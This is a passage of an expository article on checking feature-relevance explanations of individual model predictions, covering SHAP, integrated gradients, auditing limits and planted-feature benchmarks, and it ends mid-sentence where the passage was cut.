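# Checking feature-relevance explanations of individual predictions without ground truth, and what retraining tests leave unchecked

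## What a relevance vector says about one prediction

A feature-relevance explanation is a list of numbers measuring how much each input to a machine-learning model counted toward one of its predictions. Researchers build these explanations because the most accurate models, including deep neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, are too complicated for anyone to see directly why they produced a particular output.

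Here, a model is a function that takes in features, such as a patient's age and blood results, and returns a prediction, such as the probability of a disease. An instance is one input to the model, such as a patient, an image or a sentence. An explainer is a method that takes a model and an instance and returns a relevance vector, with one number per feature. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) uses "relevance vector" in this sense and shows the vectors as coloured maps over photographs and brain scans. Other researchers write "attribution" or "contribution" for much the same thing.

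A relevance vector applies to a single instance, while a global ranking orders features by their importance over a whole dataset, so the two can differ and both be correct. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) showed this in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* with a classifier that uses a point's two coordinates to separate points inside a triangle from those around it. The coordinates matter equally over the whole dataset, but along two of the triangle's edges the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate. Both contribute together only on the hypotenuse and at the corners. The global ranking therefore doesn't show which coordinate matters for a point near either of those two edges.

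### A vector computed by hand

Suppose a hospital ward for older patients scores the risk of readmission with a linear model of three features:

risk = 1 + 0.2 × age + 3 × marker − 0.5 × walking

Here "marker" is the level of some substance in the blood and "walking" is hours walked per week. One patient is 70 years old, has a marker level of 2 and walks 4 hours a week. The score is 1 + 14 + 6 − 2 = 19.

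The obvious way to divide up this score is to take the three products as they stand, which gives the relevance vector (14, 6, −2). Age comes out far ahead. But this vector compares the patient with a person aged zero who has no marker in the blood and never walks, and the ward has no such patient. Take the ward's average patient instead, who is 80, has a marker level of 1, walks 6 hours and scores 17. Each feature's relevance is then its weight times the patient's distance from the average:

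- age: 0.2 × (70 − 80) = −2
- marker: 3 × (2 − 1) = 3
- walking: −0.5 × (4 − 6) = 1

The vector is now (−2, 3, 1), and its entries add up to 2, the gap between this patient's score and the average score. Age has gone from the largest positive entry to a negative one, although the model, the patient and the score have not changed.

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so explanation methods usually need a replacement value to stand in for an "absent" feature. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found 26 explanation methods that work by simulating the removal of features. Some put in zeros or another default, some blur part of an image, some fill the gap with a generative model, and others average the prediction over values that the feature might have taken. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give a small example in which the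 result depends on this choice. Their model multiplies two features, both equal to 1. If the replacement value is 0 for both, each feature gets a relevance of one half. If it is 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second, the first gets nothing and the second gets everything. Both vectors are correct for the comparison they make, so we can't judge whether a relevance vector is right without knowing what it compares the instance with.

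Once that comparison is fixed, the sign of an entry shows whether the feature pushed the output up (positive) or down (negative). In a classifier, Zintgraf and colleagues call these evidence for and against a class, because removing a feature with negative relevance makes the classifier more certain of that class. When they applied their method to a photograph that a network had labelled "cockatoo", the bird's face counted for the label and parts of its body counted against it. They suspected that the body was evidence for the network's second guess, a white wolf.

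Few readers want every number, and an image may have tens of thousands of them, so explainers often report only the top features. They must also choose how to rank them. Ranked by absolute size, the top two features in (−2, 3, 1) are marker and age. Ranked by how much they raised the risk, the top two are marker and walking. A doctor who sees "marker, age" without the signs could easily conclude that the patient's age raised the risk, when it lowered it. Reporting only the top features also hides how close the others came, since a feature that just missed the cutoff looks the same as one with no relevance.

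The vector describes one prediction, not the model as a whole. A second patient on the ward, aged 80 with a marker level of 1, walks only 1 hour a week and scores 19.5, almost the same as the first. Compared with the average patient, this patient's vector is (0, 0, 2.5), so walking accounts for the whole difference in score.

### Four kinds of explainer

With a linear model, anyone can divide a prediction among the features by hand. For other models, explainers use several procedures, and most of what follows involves only four of them.

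**Gradients.** For each feature, the gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Baehrens and colleagues proposed using it to explain the decisions of any classifier. For the 70-year-old patient, it equals the model's weights, (0.2, 3, −0.5). Walking has a negative gradient because more walking lowers the score, but its relevance against the average patient is positive because this patient walks less than average. The gradient is useful for deciding what to change but poorly suited to explaining what produced the score. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) make the same point in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* with two investments, one that returns 1.05 times the stake and one that returns 10 times. The second has a far larger gradient, but if an investor puts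 $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first supplies $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000.

**Integrated gradients.** A gradient can also be zero for a feature that plainly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature is the only thing that lifted the output. Their remedy is to start from a baseline input x′, made up of replacement values, and to move in a straight line to the actual input x, collecting gradients on the way:

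relevance of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

A feature's relevance is its change from the baseline times the average gradient along the path. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is one half and the feature changes by 2, so its relevance is 1, which equals the increase in the output. The entries always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice, the method needs between 20 and 300 gradient computations.

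Some explainers swap one feature at a time for its replacement value, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. Zintgraf and colleagues measure the change in the base-2 logarithm of the odds. If hiding a feature lowers the probability of a class from 0.8 to 0.5, the odds fall from 4 to 1 and the feature's relevance is 2. For images, they hide small patches because they expected a network to be fairly robust to the loss of one pixel. The method needs no access to the inside of the model, but it is slow. It can also give zero relevance to two features that carry the same information, because removing one changes nothing if the model can rely on the other.

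**Shapley values.** These come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on them the explainer known as SHAP, which medical studies use widely. All features start out absent and come in one after another, and each gets credit for the change in the output at the moment it enters. Because that change can depend on which features are already in, the method averages over every possible order. Written over sets S of features already present, out of n in total, the relevance of feature i is

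φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. Three features have six orders, but the number grows so fast that explainers for larger models must approximate, for example by sampling orders.

On a linear model, the last three procedures agree if they use the same replacement values, but they differ when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues use a model that returns the smaller of two features. The inputs are 1 and 3, and the replacement value is zero. The model outputs 1, and the question is which feature gets the credit.

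| Explainer | Patient, replaced by zero | Patient, replaced by average | Smaller of 1 and 3, replaced by zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (no replacement value) | (0.2, 3, −0.5) | (0.2, 3, −0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Integrated gradients | (14, 6, −2) | (−2, 3, 1) | (1, 0) |
| One feature at a time | (14, 6, −2) | (−2, 3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Shapley values | (14, 6, −2) | (−2, 3, 1) | (½, ½) |

Integrated gradients give all the credit to the feature that sets the minimum. Shapley values split the credit between the two features, because the output stays at zero until both are present, and whichever is added second gets the whole gain. Replacing one feature at a time gives relevances that sum to 2, although the output is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer the integrated-gradients result to the Shapley result. Ancona and colleagues explain that some such conflict is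 bound to arise because one number per feature is too little to record how features act together.

### Three questions about one explanation

Someone who asks whether an explanation is good may be asking whether this vector is correct for this instance, whether the explainer is usually correct, or whether the model relies on sensible features. People often confuse these questions, although the answer to each can differ from the answers to the others. If an explainer returns the correct vector for 95 patients in 100, a doctor holding one printout cannot tell from that figure whether the patient is among the other five. Conversely, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) allows that an explanation may be trustworthy for particular inputs even if the method behind it fails on others. A correct vector may also show that the model relies on something absurd,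 in which case the fault is in the model.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, points out that a person faced with an unexpected explanation cannot tell with confidence whether the explainer failed or the model is flawed. A reassuring explanation is just as hard to interpret, because a faulty explainer can hide a model's flaws. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features*, a study of models that detect thickened heart muscle, shows how easily checking the explanation is confused with checking the model. It recommends global SHAP rankings for verifying that a model's logic fits medical knowledge and individual SHAP vectors for decisions about single patients, and it calls the match with established cardiology "reassuring". That match is some evidence that the model relies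 on sensible features, as long as SHAP reports them correctly, but it is little evidence about any one patient's vector.

Faithfulness is how accurately a relevance vector reflects what the model did on the instance being explained. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whatever the model did. Researchers often measure plausibility by asking people directly or, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes, by comparing the features an explainer highlights with those that human annotators marked. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of how cardiovascular clinicians assessed AI explanations, one clinician approved of a SHAP chart because it put NT-proBNP, a blood marker used in diagnosing heart failure, at the top: "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." The clinician was judging plausibility, and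 an explainer that printed the textbook list of risk factors for every patient would get the same approval without using the model.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer for text that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would soon learn to distrust the model when they saw highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about a judge who reads a persuasive but unfaithful explanation alongside a prediction of reoffending and takes it for the model's reasoning. Six years later, the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validating faithfulness an open problem. For a complex model, nobody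 has the correct relevance vector to compare an explanation with.

A clinician reading one patient's explanation needs to know whether that particular vector is right. An engineer choosing an explainer for a million predictions can work with how often it is right, and an auditor checking whether a model relies on postcodes can look for patterns over many instances. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, a user study with a model that predicts patients' deterioration, explanations changed clinicians' views of which features mattered for a patient's risk and raised their trust in the model, so a wrong vector may lead a clinician to investigate the wrong thing. Even when the vector is faithful, a high SHAP value shows that a feature influenced the model, not that it caused the patient's illness, as *Cardiotoxicity of Anthracyclines and HER2‐Targeted Therapies*, a review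 of heart damage from cancer drugs, warns.

A lender who refuses an applicant and takes the stated reasons from the top of a relevance vector also depends on that single vector being right. Suppose the letter names high debt and a short credit history, but the model relied on income. The applicant may spend a year paying down debt and be refused again. Even if the explainer did well on average over last year's applications, that doesn't help this applicant, who needs the correct reasons for this refusal.

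## Why a single relevance vector is hard to check

Suppose the refused applicant hires an expert to check the vector behind the letter. The expert soon runs into a circle, which rests on three premises:

1. Grading a relevance vector requires knowing how much each feature really counted for this applicant.
2. Only someone who knows what the model did with this application can know that.
3. The lender ran an explainer because nobody knew what the model did with this application.

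If all three are true, experts can grade explanations only where nobody needs them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) write in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who knew what mattered to the model would not need to estimate it. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) argues in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* that demanding ground truth is contradictory, because if anyone could extract a model's true relevances, the model would not be a black box.

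An expert can sometimes refute a relevance vector without knowing the right one. For example, Shapley values must add up to the difference between this prediction's score and the average score, so if the difference is 2 and the entries add up to 5, the vector is wrong. But a wrong vector can also pass this test. If the difference is 2, the vectors (−2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, −2) both pass, though at most one of them can be right.

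The lender has every weight of the model and can reproduce its calculation exactly, but lacks a readable summary with one number per feature. This suggests checking explainers on models so small that anyone can write that summary by hand.

### Small transparent models

Some researchers test explainers on logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability. They take the true relevances from the model's weights and score the explainer against them. Akhavan Rahnama considers this the most reasonable kind of test available, because any mismatch must come from an error in the explainer. When testers derive the true relevances from the data instead, a mismatch may only mean that the model learned something else.

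But even for logistic regression, testers disagree about which relevance vector is correct. Some benchmarks use the model's weights, so every instance gets the same vector. Others multiply each weight by the instance's feature value. If the weights are 2 and −1 and the instance is (1, 5), the correct vector is (2, −1) by the first standard and (2, −5) by the second, so the first feature counts more under one and the second feature under the other.

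A good score on a linear model is also weak evidence that an explainer works on the models people need explained. Explainers that agree on a linear model can give different results when features interact, and a linear test doesn't include interactions.

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) went beyond linear models. They trained decision trees on six datasets of yes/no features and compared the exact Shapley values with the SHAP software's approximations. SHAP ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 113 of 3,200 instances (3.5%). So once people agree on what a vector should contain, they can use small models to detect an explainer that fails to compute it. That agreement is harder to get. Huang and Marques-Silva themselves think exact Shapley values are the wrong target, and one of the examples they give is a rule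 with only three features.

### The switch rule

Suppose a model has three features, S, A and B, each either 0 or 1. Its output equals A when S is 1 and B when S is 0. There are only eight possible inputs, so anyone can list the model's output for each. When all three features are 1, the output is 1, and the question is how much each feature contributed to it.

One way to answer is to follow the calculation. A program that applies the rule looks up S, finds a 1, then looks up A and returns its value. It never looks up B, so on this view only S and A were relevant.

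Flipping one feature at a time gives a different answer, in which only A counts. Changing A to 0 changes the output to 0. Changing S to 0 makes the program return B, which is also 1, so the output stays the same. Changing B has no effect either.

Shapley values disagree with both. Suppose the features are independent fair coin flips, and let v be the average output when some features keep their values and the rest are averaged out:

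- With no feature known, v is 0.5.
- With only S known, the output equals an unknown A, so v is still 0.5.
- With only A known, the switch selects A half the time, for an output of 1, and an unknown B the other half. So v is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The same goes for B.
- With S and B known, the output again equals an unknown A, and v is 0.5.
- With S and A known, or A and B, or all three, v is 1.

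These values of v give the following credits in the six possible orders:

| Order of entry | S | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, A, B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| S, B, A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, S, B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| A, B, S | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B, S, A | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B, A, S | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

S gets zero because the gain from adding it right after A cancels the loss from adding it right after B. B gets a positive value, although the program never read it, because someone who doesn't know how the switch is set would still raise their estimate of the output on learning that B is 1.

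These answers are all correct. They differ because following the calculation shows which input values the program used, flipping one value at a time shows which single change would alter the output, and Shapley values show how far each input value moves the expected output on average.

Huang and Marques-Silva prefer another standard, under which a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that fixes the output whatever values the others take. Here those sets are {S, A} and {A, B}, so S is relevant, and they regard its Shapley value of zero as a serious failure. They find the opposite failure, an irrelevant feature with a nonzero value, when S is 1, A is 0 and B is 1. S and A then fix the output at 0, yet B still gets 0.125. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) scores each feature by the share of minimal sets that contain it. For the instance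 with three 1s, the vector is (0.5, 1, 0.5).

Their objection to Shapley values has some merit, but the minimal sets are not a more neutral standard. Under those sets, B gets as much credit as S, although the program used S and ignored B. A tester who graded by the minimal sets would penalize an explainer that reported exactly what the program looked up.

The circularity argument rests on the assumption that anyone who knew what the model did could grade the relevance vector. The switch rule is fully known, yet the grade still depends on which standard is used. An explainer that returns (0, 0.375, 0.125) matches the Shapley values exactly, but it is wrong about two of the three features if relevance means what the program used.

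### True to the model or true to the data

There are also two ways to average out an absent feature, which give the same result when the features are independent coin flips. When features are correlated, one way can give a feature zero relevance while the other does not.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives the example of a model that returns one yes/no feature and ignores another that is correlated with it. To add numbers, suppose the two features agree 90% of the time and both are 1 for this instance. The interventional method averages the absent feature over the whole dataset, regardless of the known feature's value, so the ignored feature gets 0 and the used one gets 0.5. The observational method, often called conditional, averages only over instances that share the known value. Knowing only that the ignored feature is 1 then raises the expected output from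 0.5 to 0.9. The ignored feature is credited with that 0.4 increase when it is added before the used one, and with nothing when it is added after. Averaging the two orders gives it 0.2, and the used feature drops to 0.3.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that whether the 0.2 is an error depends on what the explanation is for. Using a health survey with 25,535 participants, they built a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They left body mass index (BMI) out of the model. Interventional Shapley values gave BMI no credit, while observational ones gave it some and reduced the shares of the other features. The observational result could help an auditor who suspects that a model is using other features as stand-ins for a sensitive one that its makers removed, even though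 it credits a feature the model doesn't use.

Their other two examples favor different rankings. In the first, Chen and colleagues imagined loan applicants moving their top-ranked features to the average value one by one. The predicted risk of default fell much further when applicants followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the observational one. This result was almost guaranteed, because the model was linear in the log odds, and in such a model a feature's interventional value is exactly the change from moving it to its average. In the second, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000 and fitted a model that tends to pick a few genes from each correlated group. The observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, which matters more to a biologist than which ones the model happened to pick.

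Chen and colleagues think explanations should be true to the model for most uses, and an applicant who wants the real reasons for a refusal should agree. By that standard, crediting a feature the model never used is an error. But interventional values depend on running the model on combinations of feature values that may never occur, such as a very large waist with a very low BMI. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland reject the interventional method for risk management for this reason, while Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend it for almost everything.

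Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that a model's explanations can depend on how it handles these impossible inputs. They consider data in which two features are always equal, so every real instance lies on a diagonal. By changing a model only off the diagonal, they can give it the interventional Shapley values of a different model while leaving its predictions on the real data unchanged. Two lenders' models could therefore make the same prediction for every real applicant but produce different explanations.

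### Checking explanations against other people's cases

Suppose the applicant instead pools letters with other applicants. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how many letters they would need for an audit. The auditor, who could be a regulator or a group of users, sees a random sample of instances with the model's decision and the explanation for each, but can't look inside the model or choose new inputs to try.

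In this setting, an explanation consists of a region around the instance and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model within that region. For instance, the Anchors method returns a box of feature values within which the decision mostly stays the same, and a gradient amounts to a linear classifier in a small ball. The local loss of an explanation is the share of data points in its region on which the simple classifier and the model disagree. The auditor picks the highest acceptable local loss, γ, and tries to estimate how many explanations exceed it.

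The number of letters the auditor needs depends mainly on locality, λ, which is the probability that a random data point falls into the smallest region the explainer uses for any explanation. If λ is 1%, about 100 applicants from a pool of 10,000 letters will fall into even the smallest region, and the auditor can compare their decisions with what the explanation implies. If λ is one in a million, probably nobody else in the same pool will fall into that region.

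Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this limit applies to any auditing procedure. For every auditor there is a classifier and an explainer with locality λ on which the auditor gives a wrong estimate at least a third of the time if the number of samples is at most

c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

where ε is the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances and c₀ and c₁ are constants. When ε is small, this grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. They also describe an auditor who succeeds with about

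1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε₁ is the tolerance on the threshold and ε₂ the tolerance on the estimated share. With λ at 1% and both γ and ε₁ at 0.1, the second term alone comes to a million. That many samples would be enough, though fewer might do.

Explainers often can't use larger regions without becoming inaccurate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with data on three concentric spheres, where the model assigns the middle sphere to one class and the inner and outer spheres to the other. At any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation whose region is a ball either disagrees with the model on at least a sixth of the data in that region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is about one data point in 20,000 with 10 features and one in 69 trillion with 30. If an explainer shrinks the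 region to the instance itself, the explanation is perfectly accurate but worthless, because it only repeats the prediction.

*Learning Conditional Averages* (2026), a later paper on learning theory, supports the negative result for explanations like those of Anchors and links the difficulty to the same tiny regions. On tables with few features, however, Anchors can produce regions large enough to audit. Even then, a successful audit settles whether an individual applicant's letter is correct only if enough other people fall into that applicant's region.

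Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model. Their bounds don't cover Shapley values, because it isn't clear what region or local classifier a Shapley vector would correspond to.

### What readers can infer from a correct vector

People usually want to use a relevance vector to predict something, such as whether a higher income would have helped. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for many kinds of model, such predictions from Shapley values can be no better than guessing, even if the values are computed perfectly.

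Even two models with a single feature can give it the same relevance but respond in opposite ways to a small change in it. Suppose both models score an applicant by income, scaled so that the applicant's income is 1 and the baseline is 0. The first model outputs the income itself. The second model's output rises from 0 to 2 as income goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, passing through 1 at the applicant's income. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the applicant, so completeness requires the relevance of income to be 1 in both. But a small raise would increase the applicant's score under the first model and reduce it under the second.

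The theorems generalise this example. They apply to every explainer that is complete and also linear, which here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the relevance it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. The theorems need two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the instance, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
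- The possible models include those that behave in any way the user wants to test near the instance and are made of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can represent such functions.

Under these assumptions, for any relevance value and any behaviour near the instance, some possible model has both. If a user tries to distinguish two behaviours using only the vector, the rates at which they correctly identify each one therefore add up to at most 100% in the worst case over possible models, which is no better than flipping a coin.

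The theorem describes the worst case, and explanations might be more reliable for real models. For a very simple family of models, with one feature and one random coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the sign of the relevance gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test instances per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the actual changes in the output with what SHAP and integrated gradients would lead a user to expect. Both methods performed close to chance in almost every experiment. These experiments are better evidence about practice than the theorem, but they cover only two tasks, judging whether to raise or lower a feature and judging whether the output is sensitive to it.

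The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, which reliably show whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. Gradients and two related methods also did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but no method clearly did so on the images. Model complexity does not explain every failure. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one number per feature is inadequate even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and recommends scoring groups of features instead.

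Someone who can run the model has a more direct option, which is to change the feature and see what happens. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate what this costs when there is a known limit L on how fast the output can change. To find out whether any change of up to δ in one feature moves the output by at least ε, the user tries n random changes. This never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability of at least

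1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L at 1, ε at 0.01 and δ at 0.05, five tries give a 92% chance of detection. When features can change together, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and answering the same question for ten features takes roughly 20,000 runs. The user can answer the question this way without a relevance vector, but the runs require access that the applicant with the letter doesn't have.

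Günther and colleagues ask what the applicant can learn without that access. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other instances that the prediction alone had left possible. A gradient is informative about a linear model because it fixes all the weights. If the model can also have tiny wiggles, too small to matter for any prediction, the gradient at a single point can be anything and is no longer informative. Similarly, no finite number of SHAP vectors is informative about decision trees of unlimited depth. This standard is strict because it counts only what a reader can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations together could support conclusions that are only probable.

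Their positive results are still partly circular, because the reader must already know that the model is simple in some respect. If the lender reveals that the model is a decision tree with at most a certain depth, the applicant can use a SHAP vector to rule out some of the ways it might treat other people, but without that information the applicant can't rule out any.

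## Synthetic data with known discriminative features

Even when nobody knows how a complex model used an input, a tester can control the model's training data. Suppose the tester generates ten random features and lets only two determine the label. Those two are discriminative, meaning they carry information about the label whether or not a model uses them. A model that predicts the label well should be using them, so an explanation that highlights the other eight is probably wrong.

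The test has four steps:

1. Generate the instances and choose a rule by which a few planted features determine the label.
2. Train a model until it predicts the label well on new instances.
3. Run the explainer on some of those predictions.
4. Score each relevance vector against the list of planted features.

One common score is precision, the share of the explainer's top k features that the tester planted, where k is usually the number of planted features. Another is recall, the share of the planted features that the explainer found. For explainers that select a set of features without ranking them, testers often report recall as the "true positive rate" alongside the "false discovery rate", which is one minus precision. Other testers score the whole relevance vector by dividing the sum of absolute relevance on the planted features by the sum over all features.

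These scores can rank two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose there are five features and the tester made only the first two discriminative. The vector (6, 0, 2, 1, 1) has a precision of 50%, because its top two features are the first and third, but 60% of its relevance is on the discriminative features. The vector (3, 3, 2, 2, 2) has a precision of 100%, but only 50% of its relevance is on those features. Akhavan Rahnama leans towards rank-based scores for tabular data, because users usually see the features sorted by importance, but considers the best choice an open question.

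### Fixed and changing relevant features

In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) introduced L2X, an explainer that learns to pick the features most informative about a model's output. They tested it on four synthetic datasets with ten features each. In three of them, the same features determine the label of every instance. In one of these, the label depends only on the product of the first two features, and neither feature predicts it on its own. An explainer can get a perfect score on each of these three datasets by returning the same ranking for every instance.

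The fourth dataset works like the switch rule. The first feature comes from a bell curve centred on either 3 or −3, with equal probability. In one case features 2 to 5 determine the label, and in the other features 6 to 9 do. The first feature counts as relevant in both cases, although, as the switch rule showed, not under every definition of relevance. An explainer that always returned features 1 to 5 would now be right about all five on half the instances and only about feature 1 on the other half, for an average precision of 60%. A tester therefore needs to compare any score on such data with the best score a fixed list could achieve.

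Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *INVASE*, presented an explainer that can select a different number of features for each instance. Its six test datasets have eleven features. As *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* (2023) describes them, three have fixed relevant features, and in the other three the relevant features depend on the sign of x₁₁. The probability that the label is 1 is 1/(1 + e^γ), and in one of the changing datasets

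γ = x₁x₂ if x₁₁ < 0, and otherwise γ = x₃² + x₄² + x₅² + x₆² − 4

Each instance has either two or four relevant features besides x₁₁. L2X must return the same number of features for every instance, so it either leaves out relevant features for some instances or adds irrelevant ones for others. *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022) makes the task harder by raising the number of features to 100, most of them unrelated to the label.

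*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) generates 5,000 synthetic instances with 20 features in several well-separated clusters. Each cluster has its own random list of relevant features and weights, so the correct explanation can differ between clusters but is the same for every instance within a cluster.

### Planted shapes in images

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, tested sixteen explainers on images of 64 by 64 pixels with planted tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris. Each dataset has 40,000 images, and there are four versions of the task:

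- A T shape near the top left marks one class and an L shape near the bottom right marks the other.
- The shapes are in the same places but multiply the background's brightness instead of adding to it.
- Both shapes appear in every image, and the class depends on whether their brightness shifts go in the same direction.
- The T or L moves and turns from image to image.

Each version comes with three backgrounds (independent noise in every pixel, blurred noise and photographs), making twelve datasets. Clark and colleagues trained logistic regression on the first version, and a plain multi-layer network and a convolutional network on all or most of them. They set the strength of the shapes so that average test accuracy was at least 80%.

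The relevant pixels change between images only when the shapes move. In the first two versions, the positions of the T and the L both count as relevant in every image, because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L. An explanation that always marked the same pixels, those of the two shapes, would therefore get a perfect score on every image in three of the four versions.

Clark and colleagues scored the explainers on precision, on the share of relevance that falls on the planted pixels, and on the earth mover's distance. The earth mover's distance measures how far the relevance would have to move to cover the planted shape, so relevance just outside the shape is penalized less than relevance in the opposite corner.

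They also scored four maps made without the model: two edge detectors, random numbers and the image itself. On blurred noise, one of the edge detectors, a Laplace filter, scored higher than nearly all the explainers in the moving-shape and two-shape versions. The filter doesn't use the model, so a map can score well on this data by highlighting the shape without being faithful to the model. Comparisons like this should be standard in planted-feature tests, because without them an explainer that merely traces outlines looks good.

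No explainer scored best overall. Scores also depended on the model, even when the models were almost equally accurate. For moving shapes on blurred noise, the plain network was 99.5% accurate and the convolutional network 100%, but explanations of the convolutional network scored better. Clark and colleagues warn that the moving shapes needed such a strong signal that they stood out more than objects usually do in real images.

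### Altered photographs and reviews

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) planted features in natural data instead. Their first example is a hypothetical model that detects cancer in X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre. If the cancer centre prints a timestamp in the corner of its images, the model may learn to use the timestamp. But a tester who adds timestamps to the cancer images doesn't know whether the model uses them, because the model could be relying on the tumours.

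Zhou and colleagues therefore weaken the link between the original content and the label. They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise, so when r is 0.5, the new labels are independent of the original images. They then alter the images according to the new labels, for instance by adding a watermark to every image with a positive label. A model that doesn't use the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. When r is 0.5, its chance of classifying at least 95% of 200 test images correctly is less than one in 10⁴⁰.

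A model can also recognise a negative image by its missing watermark. The correct region therefore includes every place where an alteration could have appeared, even in images without one.

For their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs of each of eight bird species and trained 100 networks to tell similar species apart. For each network, they used random labels and one of five image alterations: blurring, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, pixel noise or a watermark. About 70 networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and they expected nearly all the relevance to fall in the altered region. None of the five explainers achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its relevance in regions that covered 40% of the image. A random map would place 40% there. SHAP also worked better on conspicuous watermarks than on faint ones, although people most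 need an explainer to find faint artefacts.

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on beer reviews. They assigned random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The model was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. Its attention weights set how heavily it drew on each word, and people often read such weights as relevance. Articles made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention. Models that first select some words and then predict from those alone did much better, and most selected the articles almost perfectly. But when only the articles in one half of each review were informative, these models also selected some articles from the other half.

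This design gives much stronger evidence that the model uses the planted features than training on synthetic data alone does. But it doesn't quite justify expecting 100%. High accuracy limits how often something outside the altered region changes the decision, but most explainers explain the score behind the decision. The watermark could determine a network's decision while a bird's plumage still moved the probability from 0.97 to 0.99. A faithful vector would then give the plumage some relevance.

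### Whether the model uses what the tester planted

When an explanation disagrees with the planted features, the tester can't tell whether the explanation is wrong about the model or the model learned something else. Akhavan Rahnama calls this the blame problem and considers it the main weakness of tests on synthetic data.

Trained models sometimes ignore planted features. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which objects in the centre and at the edge were both supposed to matter. The network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A test that treated both as relevant would have penalised an explainer for correctly giving the centre no relevance. Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier benchmark of dogs and birds. It paired each animal with a particular background and treated the background as the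 correct explanation, but a model could reach high accuracy using the animal alone, the background alone or both.

Both cases involve redundant features, which give a model more than one way to reach the same label. Agarwal and colleagues describe the simplest version, in which the label depends on features A and B, but an accurate model may use C and D instead because they are correlated with A and B. An explainer that correctly identifies C and D then gets a precision of zero when scored against A and B.

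A planted feature can also matter too little for a model to need it. In one of the L2X datasets, the label depends on

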